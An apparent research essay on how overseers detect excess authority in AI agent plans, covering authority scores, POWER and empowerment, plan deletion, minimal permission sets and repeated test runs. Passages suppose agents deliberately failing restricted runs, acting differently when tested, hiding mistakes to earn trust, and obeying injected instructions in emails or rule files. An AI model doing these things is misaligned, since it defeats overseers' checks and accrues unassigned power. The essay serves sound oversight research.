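- **External reach:** contact with anything at or beyond the edge of the agent's environment
- **Secrets:** access to sensitive data
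- **Scope:** how widely the action takes effect
- **Persistence:** whatever lasts beyond the intended operation

They use these scores to train a model to take less, but the arithmetic also works for reviewing a plan. Writing z(a) for the six scores of action a, the plan's scores are

z(plan) = max over all steps of z(a)

Each task also has a *sufficient-authority envelope*, z_req, which is the most it needs on each dimension. The excess is

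Δ = max(z(plan) − z_req, 0)

Both formulas apply to each dimension separately. The following table uses invented scores for the sales plan.

| | Writing | Execution | External reach | Secrets | Scope | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the permanent credential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Query the whole warehouse | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Save the report | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
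| Create the agent's own scheduled job | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Plan (highest in each column)** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Envelope** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Excess** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Producing the report requires running a query, reaching the warehouse and saving a file, so the first three columns cancel out. The envelope has 0 for secrets because the sales table contains no customer details, and 0 for persistence because the company's scheduler can start the job each Monday. The overseer can see what kind of access to cut from the excess, (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9). Negative differences count as zero, so writing fewer files can't offset a permanent credential.

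Taking the maximum can hide improvements to a plan. Suppose the agent drops the scheduled job but keeps the permanent credential. The new plan is clearly better, but the persistence score is still 0.9, so the excess doesn't change. Adding up the steps' scores would reflect the improvement, but it would also penalise plans with many small, necessary steps. It's probably best to keep the maximum and also show the overseer the separate rows.

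Tu and Tu score every action twice, first from the command itself and then from what changed when it ran. They keep the higher score on each dimension. A blocked command still counts, because the agent attempted it. An overseer who reviews a plan before it runs has only the first score and could miss an unexpected effect.

The numbers also depend on judgement. Tu and Tu acknowledge that their dimensions, weights and envelopes may not be entirely correct, and they leave testing other ways to calculate the excess for future work. The envelope is the hardest part to supply for a new task, because someone has to know what the task needs. Scoring the minimal variant on the same six dimensions would provide an envelope based on a plan that the overseer can test.

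The six dimensions miss some gains. Yang and colleagues list five kinds of over-privilege, and one of them, getting around validation or approval steps, has no dimension of its own here. Computing time and money don't have one either, but they are better reported in their own units, since an excess of 38 compute-hours is more informative than a score of 0.7. The overseer's list would then have the six scores, a few quantities, and the leftover permissions by name.

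### POWER

Any list can omit something that its author didn't think of. A general measure of power could avoid this, because it would cover everything the agent is able to do. The average over reward functions that Turner and colleagues use is one such measure. Its exact definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a randomly drawn reward function, V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect under R starting from state s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on each later step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step average.

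With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 for one available state and 2/3 for two, as given earlier. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in between, where the agent can stay put or visit a second state but must return on the next step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. This limit is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, so access to the second state half the time adds half as much POWER as access all the time. This makes POWER a sensible way to compare credentials that last for different lengths of time.

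They also show that if the agent can move between two states in a single step, in both directions, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. An agent that could pick up or drop the warehouse credential whenever it liked would therefore have almost the same POWER with or without it. The credential will show up as a gain only if the calculation includes the agent's need for someone's approval to get it.

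Calculating POWER requires a finite list of states, the probability that each action leads from one to another, and the best possible behaviour for every reward function. Nobody has such a model of a company's computer systems. The definition also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable. Someone must also choose the distribution of reward functions, and that choice can reverse the result. If every reward function rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation are a practical substitute because they amount to a small sample of reward functions. However, they also depend on the designer's choice.

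### Empowerment

*Empowerment* comes from information theory and measures how much an agent's actions determine what it later observes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it using the future state of the environment. For an agent in state s that takes action a and later reaches state s\*, it is

average of log₂ [P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s)]

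The top of the fraction is the probability of reaching s\* given the action, and the bottom is the probability without knowing the action. If an agent is equally likely to press either of two buttons, and each always opens a different page, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1/2) = 2 and the empowerment is 1 bit. With four buttons and four pages, the empowerment is 2 bits. If every button opens the same page, it is 0.

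The original measure uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest value, but Song and colleagues use the agent's actual behaviour. Under their version, an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation scores zero, even if it holds an administrator's password. This is a serious gap for an overseer worried about a permanent credential that the agent may not use until next year.

The probabilities are also hard to count for language-model agents, because two differently worded sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert the text into lists of numbers and train a network to distinguish a run's true future from futures taken from other runs. They estimate empowerment by measuring how much giving the network the agent's action improves its performance. In two small games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates correlated with the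 calculated values at 0.80 to 0.94. But the method needed 800 recorded runs, which an overseer reviewing a new plan doesn't have. Asking a language model to judge empowerment instead is unreliable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates were 10 to 25 times too high even when it was given the definition and statistics from the games.

Their most relevant experiment used a shopping site's administration pages. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.) The measure therefore identified the moment when the agent gained access, without anyone labelling it in advance. But the tasks required the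 login, so a minimal variant would have included it too, and the excess from logging in was zero.

An agent can also have high empowerment while getting nothing useful done. In one set of tasks on a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, left the copy for real websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment score even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they got back counted as control over the environment.

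POWER doesn't separate useful ability from excess either. An agent that can read the sales table has more POWER than one that can't, but it needs that table for the report. With either measure, the overseer would still have to score the minimal variant and subtract that from the plan's score.

### Influence, reputation and information

Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide. Permission tables don't capture it either. Suppose two versions of the sales plan email the report to the sales director, one with only the figures and the other with an added recommendation that the director send all forecasting questions to the agent from now on. The permission, the recipient and the number of emails are the same, and all six of Tu and Tu's scores could be too. If the director follows the advice, the agent gains a part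 in decisions that nobody assigned to it.

Reputation is harder to classify. After a year of correct reports, people may stop checking the agent's work, which gives it more freedom. But any variant that did the job equally well would earn the same trust, so that trust isn't excess. Trust that the agent gained in some other way, for example by leaving its past mistakes out of the report, would count as excess.

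The information an agent gains is partly measurable. Tu and Tu's secrets score covers access to sensitive data, and Yang and colleagues have a category for tools that expose more data than a task needs. A log can show that the agent read the customer table, but not what the agent inferred or how it might use that later.

There is little evidence that anyone can measure influence over people in a real workplace. The closest work that Turner and colleagues cite measured the human's empowerment in two-player games between an agent and a human. Agents that minimised it behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. An overseer might ask how many options each plan leaves to the people around the agent. But Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Calculating the sales director's options would also need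 the same missing model of the company.

For now, the overseer can describe influence in words on a separate line of the list, noting who will read the agent's writing and which decisions depend on it. Comparing the wording of the two emails would at least show the recommendation to the director.

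## Producing the stripped-down plan

To detect excess in the agent's plan, the overseer has to score a second plan and compare the two. There are four practical ways to get one: delete steps from the agent's plan, plan the task again with some options forbidden, compute the smallest set of permissions that covers the planned calls, or ask a model to write a minimal plan.

### Deleting steps

Researchers in automated planning have studied deleting steps from plans since at least 1992, mainly to make the plans shorter and more efficient. In their models, each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run) and effects (facts it changes). A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is *perfectly justified* if removing any set of its steps would make it invalid. In *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility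 using Block-Substitution*, Noor and Siddiqui (2026) trace this definition to a paper by Fink and Yang.

The overseer can easily check one deletion by working through the remaining steps and seeing whether they still achieve the goal. But a 40-step plan has about a trillion sets of steps to try. Trying the steps one at a time isn't enough, because a plan can fail when either of two steps is removed alone but still work when both are removed. Checking single steps or pairs of consecutive steps takes a manageable amount of time, as Kokel, Katz and colleagues note in *ACPBench* (2025), but the general problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a removable set is quick to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

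Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, prove that a version with a budget is NP-complete too. Their proof uses the case where each step achieves one goal, and the goal's value equals the step's cost. Finding steps with a total value of at least 20 and a total cost of at most 20 then means finding steps whose costs add up to exactly 20. This is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

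To see deletion at work, suppose the sales plan has three more steps than before, so that it runs as follows.

| Step | Needs | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the permanent credential | Nothing | Credential |
| 2. Switch off the query log | Credential, log on | Log off |
| 3. Query the whole warehouse | Credential | Sales data, customer data |
| 4. Copy the customer table to the agent's own storage | Customer data | Private copy |
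| 5. Save the report | Sales data | Report |
| 6. Switch the query log back on | Credential, log off | Log on |
| 7. Create the agent's own scheduled job | Credential | A report every Monday |

The goal is a saved report, a new report every Monday, and a query log that is on at the end.

*Backward justification* starts from the goal and marks each step that provides a fact the goal requires, here steps 5, 6 and 7. It then marks the steps that provide facts those steps require. Saving the report requires the sales data from step 3, switching the log on requires it to be off (step 2), and several steps require the credential from step 1. Only step 4 is unmarked, because nothing uses the private copy, so the overseer deletes that step. But the method keeps both log steps, because step 6 provides a fact in the goal even though it is there only to undo step 2.

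*Greedy justification* removes a step and every later step that depends on it, then checks whether the plan still works. Removing step 2 also removes step 6. Both can be removed because the log stays on and the goal still holds. Checking consecutive pairs would have missed this because the two steps aren't next to each other. The method also removes step 4. It keeps step 3, since removing that step would also remove the report. The final plan has steps 1, 3, 5 and 7.

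Nakhost and Müller reinvented greedy justification in 2010 under the name Action Elimination. The method deletes each redundant group of actions as soon as it finds one, so it may delete the wrong group for this check. If a plan fetches the sales figures twice, once from the sales table and once by exporting the whole warehouse, either fetch could be deleted, and the method may delete the first and keep the export. A 2014 improvement by Balyo and colleagues finds all the redundant groups before deleting anything, then removes the one with the highest cost. If an overseer used side benefit as the cost, this version would delete the export.

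*Minimal plan reduction* is the problem of finding the lowest-cost valid plan that can be made by deleting steps from the original. Del Toro and colleagues explain that Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp turned this into a planning problem of its own. At each position, the planner either applies the original step at its usual cost or skips it at no cost, and the solution is the lowest-cost route to the goal. If side benefit is used as the cost, the result is the minimal variant, except that Q contains only plans made by deleting steps. Because costs add up across steps, this method suits compute-hours better than the authority scores, where the plan takes its highest score on each dimension.

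The July 2026 refinement by Del Toro and colleagues can also drop goals. Each goal has a value, and an integer program (an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers) finds the subsequence of the plan with the highest total value within a cost limit. Their earlier program tracked every fact at every step. The new one tracks a fact only at the steps that can change it, which cut the number of variables by 86% to 99.5% and made the median problem 6.3 times faster to solve. With 30 minutes allowed per run, it solved all 266 test problems at each of three cost limits, including one with a plan of 3,537 steps. The earlier program solved 255. NP-completeness is therefore unlikely to stop an overseer from using deletion on a plan short enough to read.

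This program maximises value at a fixed cost. To minimise cost instead, as the check requires, an overseer could run it at several cost limits and keep the lowest one that loses no more than ε in value. Another practical advantage of deletion is that every step in the variant comes from a plan that somebody may already have reviewed. Del Toro and colleagues give the example of space operators, who may prefer to skip some tasks rather than upload an unverified command sequence.

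But deletion can remove safeguards. A backup looks redundant because nothing in the plan depends on it unless something goes wrong. If the sales plan ended by revoking its credential, deletion would remove that step, and the agent would keep more access than under the original plan. The overseer can prevent this by writing such conditions into the goal, as with the query log above. Assigning costs doesn't solve the problem, because costs in these models can't be negative, so they can't represent a step that reduces the agent's access.

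Deletion also can't replace a broad step with a narrow one. The four steps left after greedy justification are the ones scored in the earlier authority table, so the excess is still (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9). The query of the whole warehouse stays because it is the only step that provides sales data. The narrower query would do the same job, but it isn't in the plan, and deletion can't add steps.

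Noor and Siddiqui study how to replace steps in a plan, though their aim is to make the order of steps more flexible. In one of their examples, a single lift carries two passengers in nine steps, none of which can be deleted. If a second lift is already waiting on the right floor, three new steps can replace the four that served the second passenger. One of the first lift's moves then becomes redundant, and removing it leaves seven steps. Unlike deletion, replacement requires a list of the other actions available to the agent.

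### Planning again under restrictions

An overseer who asks "why the whole warehouse, and not just the sales table?" has named the replacement that deletion could not find. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built a procedure around questions like this. They first showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. Most commonly, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan used an action rather than leaving it out. In another 35, they asked why it used one action at a certain point instead of a different one.

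In their procedure, the user asks such a question and the system turns it into a constraint. The system adds the constraint to the description of the planning problem, and the same planner solves the new problem. The user compares the two plans and can add more constraints. The user doesn't need a complete alternative in mind, because the planner fills in whatever the question left open.

For the sales plan, the overseer could forbid the listed gains one at a time. Suppose the first restriction rules out any credential that lasts more than an hour. The agent's scheduled job would then have no valid credential the following Monday, so the planner switches to the company's scheduler, which issues a new credential for each run. That restriction removes both the long-lived credential and the agent's scheduled job. The next restriction forbids every table except sales, so the planner replaces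 the warehouse query. If the overseer then forbids the sales table too, no plan works, so the overseer lifts that restriction and stops.

An agent can obey a restriction and gain just as much elsewhere. If it can't have a permanent credential, it might propose a new account that can issue short-lived credentials at any time. The overseer therefore has to score the whole list again after each round. Each round also requires a new plan, so the process could be slow when a plan has dozens of permissions.

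A failure to find a stripped-down plan is harder to interpret. Krarup and colleagues use formal models, so if a planner searches every possibility and finds no plan, the forbidden item is necessary in that model. When an AI agent working on a company's systems fails, that doesn't prove the item is necessary, because the agent may have overlooked a narrower route. *Permission Denied* tested 12 coding agents at several levels of restriction and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model, so a failure may partly reflect which agent made the attempt.

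Most agents don't plan this way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that existing controls generally enforce privilege when an agent acts, and that none of the controls it reviews gives the planner a signal about privilege while the planner chooses tools. An overseer can supply a crude version of that signal by stating the restrictions before the agent plans.

### Computing the smallest set of permissions

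Once the steps are settled, the overseer still has to decide which permissions they need. The overseer can work this out exactly if there is a table showing which calls each permission allows. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that connect to services such as Gmail and Slack. These services group their calls into *scopes*, and a user who grants a scope allows every call in it.

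Write x_v = 1 if the agent gets scope v and x_v = 0 if it doesn't. The integer program is

minimise Σ cost(v) × x_v

subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 for each planned call

where the second sum runs over only the scopes that allow that call. The condition means that at least one granted scope covers each call. Zhu and colleagues set the cost of a scope to the number of calls it allows, though a developer can choose a different cost.

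It would be simpler to take the narrowest scope for each call, but this can give the wrong answer when several scopes allow the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls have more than one route to permission. Suppose the sales report needs two calls, one to read the sales table and one to list its columns, and the company offers these invented scopes:

| Scope | Reads sales | Lists columns | Calls allowed |
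|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reader | Yes | No | 6 |
| Column viewer | No | Yes | 8 |
| Sales analyst | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Warehouse reader | Yes | Yes | 60 |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives sales reader and column viewer, which allow 6 and 8 calls, for a total of 14. The program picks sales analyst, which allows 10. But the program's total counts a call twice if two scopes share it. If sales reader and column viewer have five calls in common, together they allow only 9 distinct calls, one fewer than sales analyst, but the program still picks sales analyst. An overseer who cares about the total number of calls allowed would have to count each distinct call once.

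Zhu and colleagues found that the calculation added only 1% to 6% to the running time of an agent with no permission checks. They also used the program to audit the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 calls when 32 would have been enough, and its Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 when 5 would have been enough. However, the program returns only one minimal set even when there are several, which Xu found was the case for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph.

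A more serious limitation for the check is that MiniScope takes its list of calls from the agent's own plan. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that reads an email with a hidden instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the minimum includes permission to delete emails, and MiniScope asks the user to approve it. The calculation is correct for that plan, but the user has to notice that the plan is wrong. Similarly, if the sales agent plans to query every table, the smallest sufficient permission covers every table.

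Like the web permissions described earlier, MiniScope's scopes don't restrict the details of a call, such as who receives a Slack message. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a version of MiniScope could take the recipient from the plan and permit messages only to that person, but they worry that users would tire of approving every detail.

Other methods get their list of needs from other sources. The system in *Beyond OAuth* derives the permitted operations from the user's task, so an unnecessary step in the agent's plan would not raise the minimum. Older methods from computer security fit permissions to records of past access. *PRISM* (2026) argues that a good fit to those records doesn't show whether a task would still work with the reduced permissions, and that a new agent has no records. Shi, Chen and colleagues instead remove permissions one at a time and rerun the task in *Aletheia* (2026).

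### Asking a model for the minimum

The remaining option is to describe the task and the available tools to a language model and ask for the least access that would work. This needs no formal model of the steps and no table of permissions, so most overseers would probably try it first. AuthBench, a benchmark from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tests whether models can work out the permissions for a coding task before it runs. (*Beyond OAuth* uses the same name for an unrelated benchmark.) *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports that the leading models left out permissions the task needed and granted others that were sensitive or that the task never used.

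A model that grants permissions the task doesn't need while withholding ones it does has misjudged which permissions matter. An overseer could tell it to be stricter if it were only too generous, but here that instruction might just make it withhold more of the permissions the task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* similarly concludes that authority shouldn't be adjusted along a single scale.

*RAISE* (2026) gives figures for a closely related task, in which models write access-control policies and a set of checks tests for both kinds of error.

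| Model | Failed checks for allowing too much | Failed checks for allowing too little |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 12.4% |
| First model trained for the job | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Second model trained for the job | 23.2% | 14.8% |

All four models allowed something unnecessary more often than they withheld something necessary. The specially trained models were clearly better at avoiding excess, but Claude Opus 5 was the least likely to withhold something necessary.

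Zhu and colleagues gave models an easier version of the problem, in which each model received the agent's list of calls and the full table of scopes and had to choose the smallest sufficient set. The three commercial models of late 2025 found the optimal set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20% to 34%. Errors were rare where each call had only one possible scope, and much more common where scopes overlapped or a task involved several applications. For tasks across several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 1.12 times as many calls as the minimum, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times. Each request cost about $0.063 because the model had to read the full table. When such a table is available, there is little reason to ask a model instead of running the integer program.

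If the stripped-down plan leaves out something the task needs, the task will usually fail when someone runs it. Unnecessary items are harder to find because the task still succeeds. A model's stripped-down plan will therefore tend to be too large even after testing, and the overseer will underestimate the excess in the original plan.

A model may also be better at trimming a plan than at finding a different one. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 1,040 formal planning problems of eight types. Deciding whether a plan contains unnecessary actions was one of the easier types. The models had more trouble with *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the models' understanding of what each action does, but did little to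 improve the ability needed for landmark problems.

Both abilities matter for the check. The sales plan needs its warehouse credential because several later steps depend on it, but not every possible plan needs it. A model that can tell what the given plan needs, but can't answer the landmark question of what every possible plan needs, would leave the credential in the minimal variant. The largest models in this experiment had 27 billion parameters, however, so leading models may do considerably better.

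### Who should write the variant

The overseer could ask the agent or an independent model for a leaner version. The agent already knows the task and the tools, and if it requested too much access for convenience, a direct request for the minimum may be enough. But an agent that misjudged the scope of the task will probably misjudge it again. If the agent wanted the extra access for its own sake, it has a reason to write a version that fails and then present the failure as proof that it needed the access.

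An independent writer can produce the stripped-down plan without seeing the agent's plan. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a defence in which a separate authorisation agent reads the user's original request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule sets how widely the tool may be used and whether the request alone authorises its use, further approval is needed, or the tool is off limits. Like Anthropic's checking model, such a writer can't be persuaded by the agent's arguments because it never sees them.

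The independent model may be less capable, though, especially if the overseer picks a small one to save money. The gap between commercial and open models in Zhu and colleagues' test suggests capability could make a large difference. A weak model may fail to find the narrow route and produce a variant almost as broad as the original, or one that doesn't do the task. If the independent model is another copy of the agent's model, it may well share the agent's misjudgements.

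The overseer doesn't have to trust either writer completely, because a leaner plan that does the task is evidence of excess no matter who wrote it. It makes sense to collect plans from both and keep the leanest one that works. The writer's ability and honesty matter most when nobody produces a leaner plan, especially if the only attempt came from the agent under review.

The four methods also work well in sequence. Planning again or asking a model can introduce narrower steps, deletion can then remove whatever they make redundant, and the integer program can fit permissions to the remaining calls.

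| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting steps | Each step's preconditions and effects, and a goal that includes any safeguards | Narrower steps that are not in the plan |
| Planning again under restrictions | A planner or capable agent, and a new plan for each restriction | Gains that nobody thought to forbid, and narrow routes that the planner overlooks |
| Computing the smallest permission set | A list of calls, and a table of which permissions allow them | Unnecessary calls in the list, and limits on the details of each call |
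| Asking a model | A description of the task and tools, and a way to test the result | Unnecessary access that doesn't make the task fail |

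## Running both versions to see whether the task still gets done

Running a stripped-down plan is the surest way to find out whether it still does the task. *Aletheia*, which Shi and colleagues released in September 2026, is the closest working example of the whole check. It examines what they call rules, the files of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start work on a project. These files normally explain how to build and test the software, but an attacker can plant other instructions in them.

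### How Aletheia works

In the running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function from calculateTotal to calculate_total without changing what it does. The project's rule file requires the agent to first upload an archive to an outside server. The rename doesn't need the upload, but an agent could do both and still rename the function correctly, so checking the finished code wouldn't show whether the upload had happened.

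Aletheia first has a language model translate the rule into typed declarations, each naming one operation and the resource it acts on. The upload becomes three declarations: read the archive, run the file-transfer program, and connect to the server. Aletheia then sets up a sandbox (an isolated working environment) that allows all three operations, and three more that each leave out a different one. All four also allow some baseline access, such as editing the source files. Shi and colleagues fix this baseline in advance, so describing the upload as a prerequisite in the rule doesn't add it to the baseline.

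Before each run, Aletheia restores the project to its original state so that no run can reuse earlier work. The agent always receives the same task and the same rule, including the instruction to upload. Deleting that instruction would change the agent's orders as well as its access. When a sandbox blocks the connection, the agent can adapt and continue the rename. The same tests then check every result for the new name, confirm that the old one is gone, and compare the function's output for empty, ordinary and discounted shopping carts.

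Write A for the set of operations that a sandbox allows. Permission r is unnecessary for the task if

the full run passes, the run without r passes, and A(without r) is strictly smaller than A(full)

The last condition is that the permissions must not overlap. Suppose the rule also requests access to the whole project folder, which contains the archive. Removing the archive permission then changes nothing, because the agent can still read the archive through the folder permission. Even if both runs passed, they wouldn't show whether the agent needed the archive.

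If all three conditions hold, the agent has completed the task without the access that Aletheia removed, as long as the tests are sound and the sandbox blocks what it should. Comparing two lists of permissions can't confirm that the sandbox works. *Permission Denied* describes a useful precaution. Before the agent starts, automatic probes try to get around each restriction, for instance from a nested shell. If the sandbox fails a required probe, the researchers discard it and set up a new one.

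### What the results cover

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack rules in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 benign ones. That 3.5% false-positive rate matters more when almost every rule is harmless. On the benign rules, the process took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per rule.

But Shi and colleagues tested every rule on the same small renaming task, with one model, GPT-5.5. A rename needs hardly any access beyond the baseline, so almost anything else a rule requests will be unnecessary for the task. A harmless rule about publishing new releases could be flagged for requesting network access, which a rename doesn't use. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say a flag means only that the rule requests more than the tested task needs.

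The agent also completed the task very reliably. Aletheia can flag a rule only if the full run passes, so the agent must have completed the rename in all 314 full runs on attack rules. Agents fail many real tasks more often, which makes a pair of runs much harder to interpret.

Also, the suspected source of excess was the rule, not the agent. An overseer could use the same procedure on an agent's own plan by taking the declarations from the plan. But the agent could fail the restricted runs on purpose, just as it could write a variant that fails, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test. Having a different agent carry out the restricted runs would be safer.

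### Removing permissions one at a time or together

For a plan with n permissions, Aletheia needs n + 1 runs, one with all the permissions and one with each permission removed in turn. A plan with 20 permissions takes 21 runs. Testing every subset would take 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, runs.

Testing the removal of each permission separately takes less work, but it can't show which permissions the agent could lose together. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can each do the rename. The task succeeds without the first tool and without the second, so Aletheia correctly lists each as unnecessary, but the task may fail if both are removed. An overseer who deleted everything on Aletheia's list could end up with a plan that doesn't work.

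One remedy is to make the deletions cumulative. The overseer removes a permission, runs the task, and restores the permission only if the task fails, then moves on to the next. This also takes 21 runs for 20 permissions, though they can't all run at once, and it ends with a set of permissions that has passed the task together. With the two editing tools, the overseer would remove the first and keep the second.

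Software engineers use a similar method called *delta debugging*, which cuts down an input that crashes a program until only the parts that cause the crash remain. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that the result is *1-minimal*, meaning that no single element can be removed, but a smaller solution may still exist. Suppose a plan requests the sales reader, column viewer and sales analyst scopes from the earlier example. If the overseer removes sales analyst first, the task still passes, but the other two scopes then have to stay, even though sales analyst alone would have been enough. Because the order matters, it makes sense to try removing the most worrying permissions first.

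A single pass through the list is enough only if the task is *monotone*, meaning that if it fails with some set of permissions, it also fails with any subset of them. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity among delta debugging's core assumptions. The assumption is usually reasonable here, but *PRISM* notes that extra tools occasionally lower an agent's success rate by giving it too many choices.

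*PRISM* also describes a way to estimate results for untested combinations of tools. It defines a tool's necessity as how much the probability of success drops when the agent loses that tool. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers ran 512 trials with various tools missing, then trained a model on the outcomes to predict the rest. They compared its predictions with those of methods that use fewer resources.

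| Basis for predicting whether the task succeeds | Accuracy with one or two tools removed | Accuracy with only 20% to 40% of tools left |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent uses each tool | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| Asking the agent's own model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Analysing how the tools connect | 76.4% | 66.2% |
| Model trained on 512 runs | 88.7% | 81.4% |

Running the task clearly worked better than asking about it, though the agents used models from 2024, and newer models may be better at predicting what they need. All four methods did worse when most of the tools were gone, the condition closest to a minimal variant. An overseer should therefore use such predictions to choose a variant and then run it.

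How often an assistant uses a tool is a poor guide to whether the task requires it. In one case, an assistant had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With full access, it used the command line in 31% of runs, but removing the command line made no difference beyond noise, because the assistant could read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. Removing the cloud-storage reader cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

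### How chance affects a single pair of runs

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks in 12 configurations, for 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst scores across the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in five attempts out of five.

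If a permission raises an agent's success rate from 70% to 90%, and a reviewer runs each version once, both runs will succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A reviewer who relies on that single comparison will therefore conclude that this helpful permission is unnecessary 63% of the time.

| Success rate with the permission | Success rate without it | Chance that one pair calls it unnecessary |
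|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% |

A single pair of runs is therefore more likely to flag the helpful permission in the second row than the useless one in the third. Aletheia also uses the same full run in every comparison, so it can't flag anything if that run fails.

In one sense the 63% are not mistakes, because the agent did complete the task without the permission. Whether that is good enough depends on what the user asked for. The company wants a sales report every Monday. An agent with a 70% success rate would miss about 16 Mondays a year, compared with about 5 at 90%. For a recurring task, V should be a success rate rather than the result of a single run.

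### How many runs it takes

A few extra runs don't help much. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding agents and models by their average scores over three runs, and the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs needed to tell two success rates apart:

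n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.960, which gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance), and z₂ = 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For 70% and 90%,

n = (1.960 × 0.566 + 0.842 × 0.548)² / 0.2² ≈ 62

so each version has to run about 62 times. Telling 80% from 90% would take about 200 runs each. Testing 20 permissions separately at 62 runs per version would take 21 × 62 = 1,302 runs, and even if none of the permissions made any difference, about one of the 20 would appear to.

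This test also can't show that the two versions are equally good, because it can miss a real difference when there are too few runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a *non-inferiority* test instead. The tester decides in advance how large a loss is acceptable (the check's ε), then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions. The leaner version passes if the whole interval lies above −ε.

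Suppose the full sales plan succeeds in 56 of 62 runs and the minimal variant in 55. The difference is only −1.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from about −12.4 to +9.2. The variant therefore passes with a tolerance of 15 points, but the result is inconclusive with a tolerance of 5. If both versions truly succeed 90% of the time, an 80% chance of passing requires about 566 runs of each version at a tolerance of 5 points, or about 142 at 10 points.

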